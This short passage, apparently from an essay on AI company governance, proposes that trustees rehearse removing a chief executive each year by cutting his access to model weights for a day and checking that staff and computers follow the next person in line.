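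Trustees could also rehearse a removal once a year. They would withdraw the chief executive's access to the model weights for a day and check whether the staff and computers accepted instructions from the next person in line. If the handover required the chief executive's password, the trustees would find out while he was still willing to share it.
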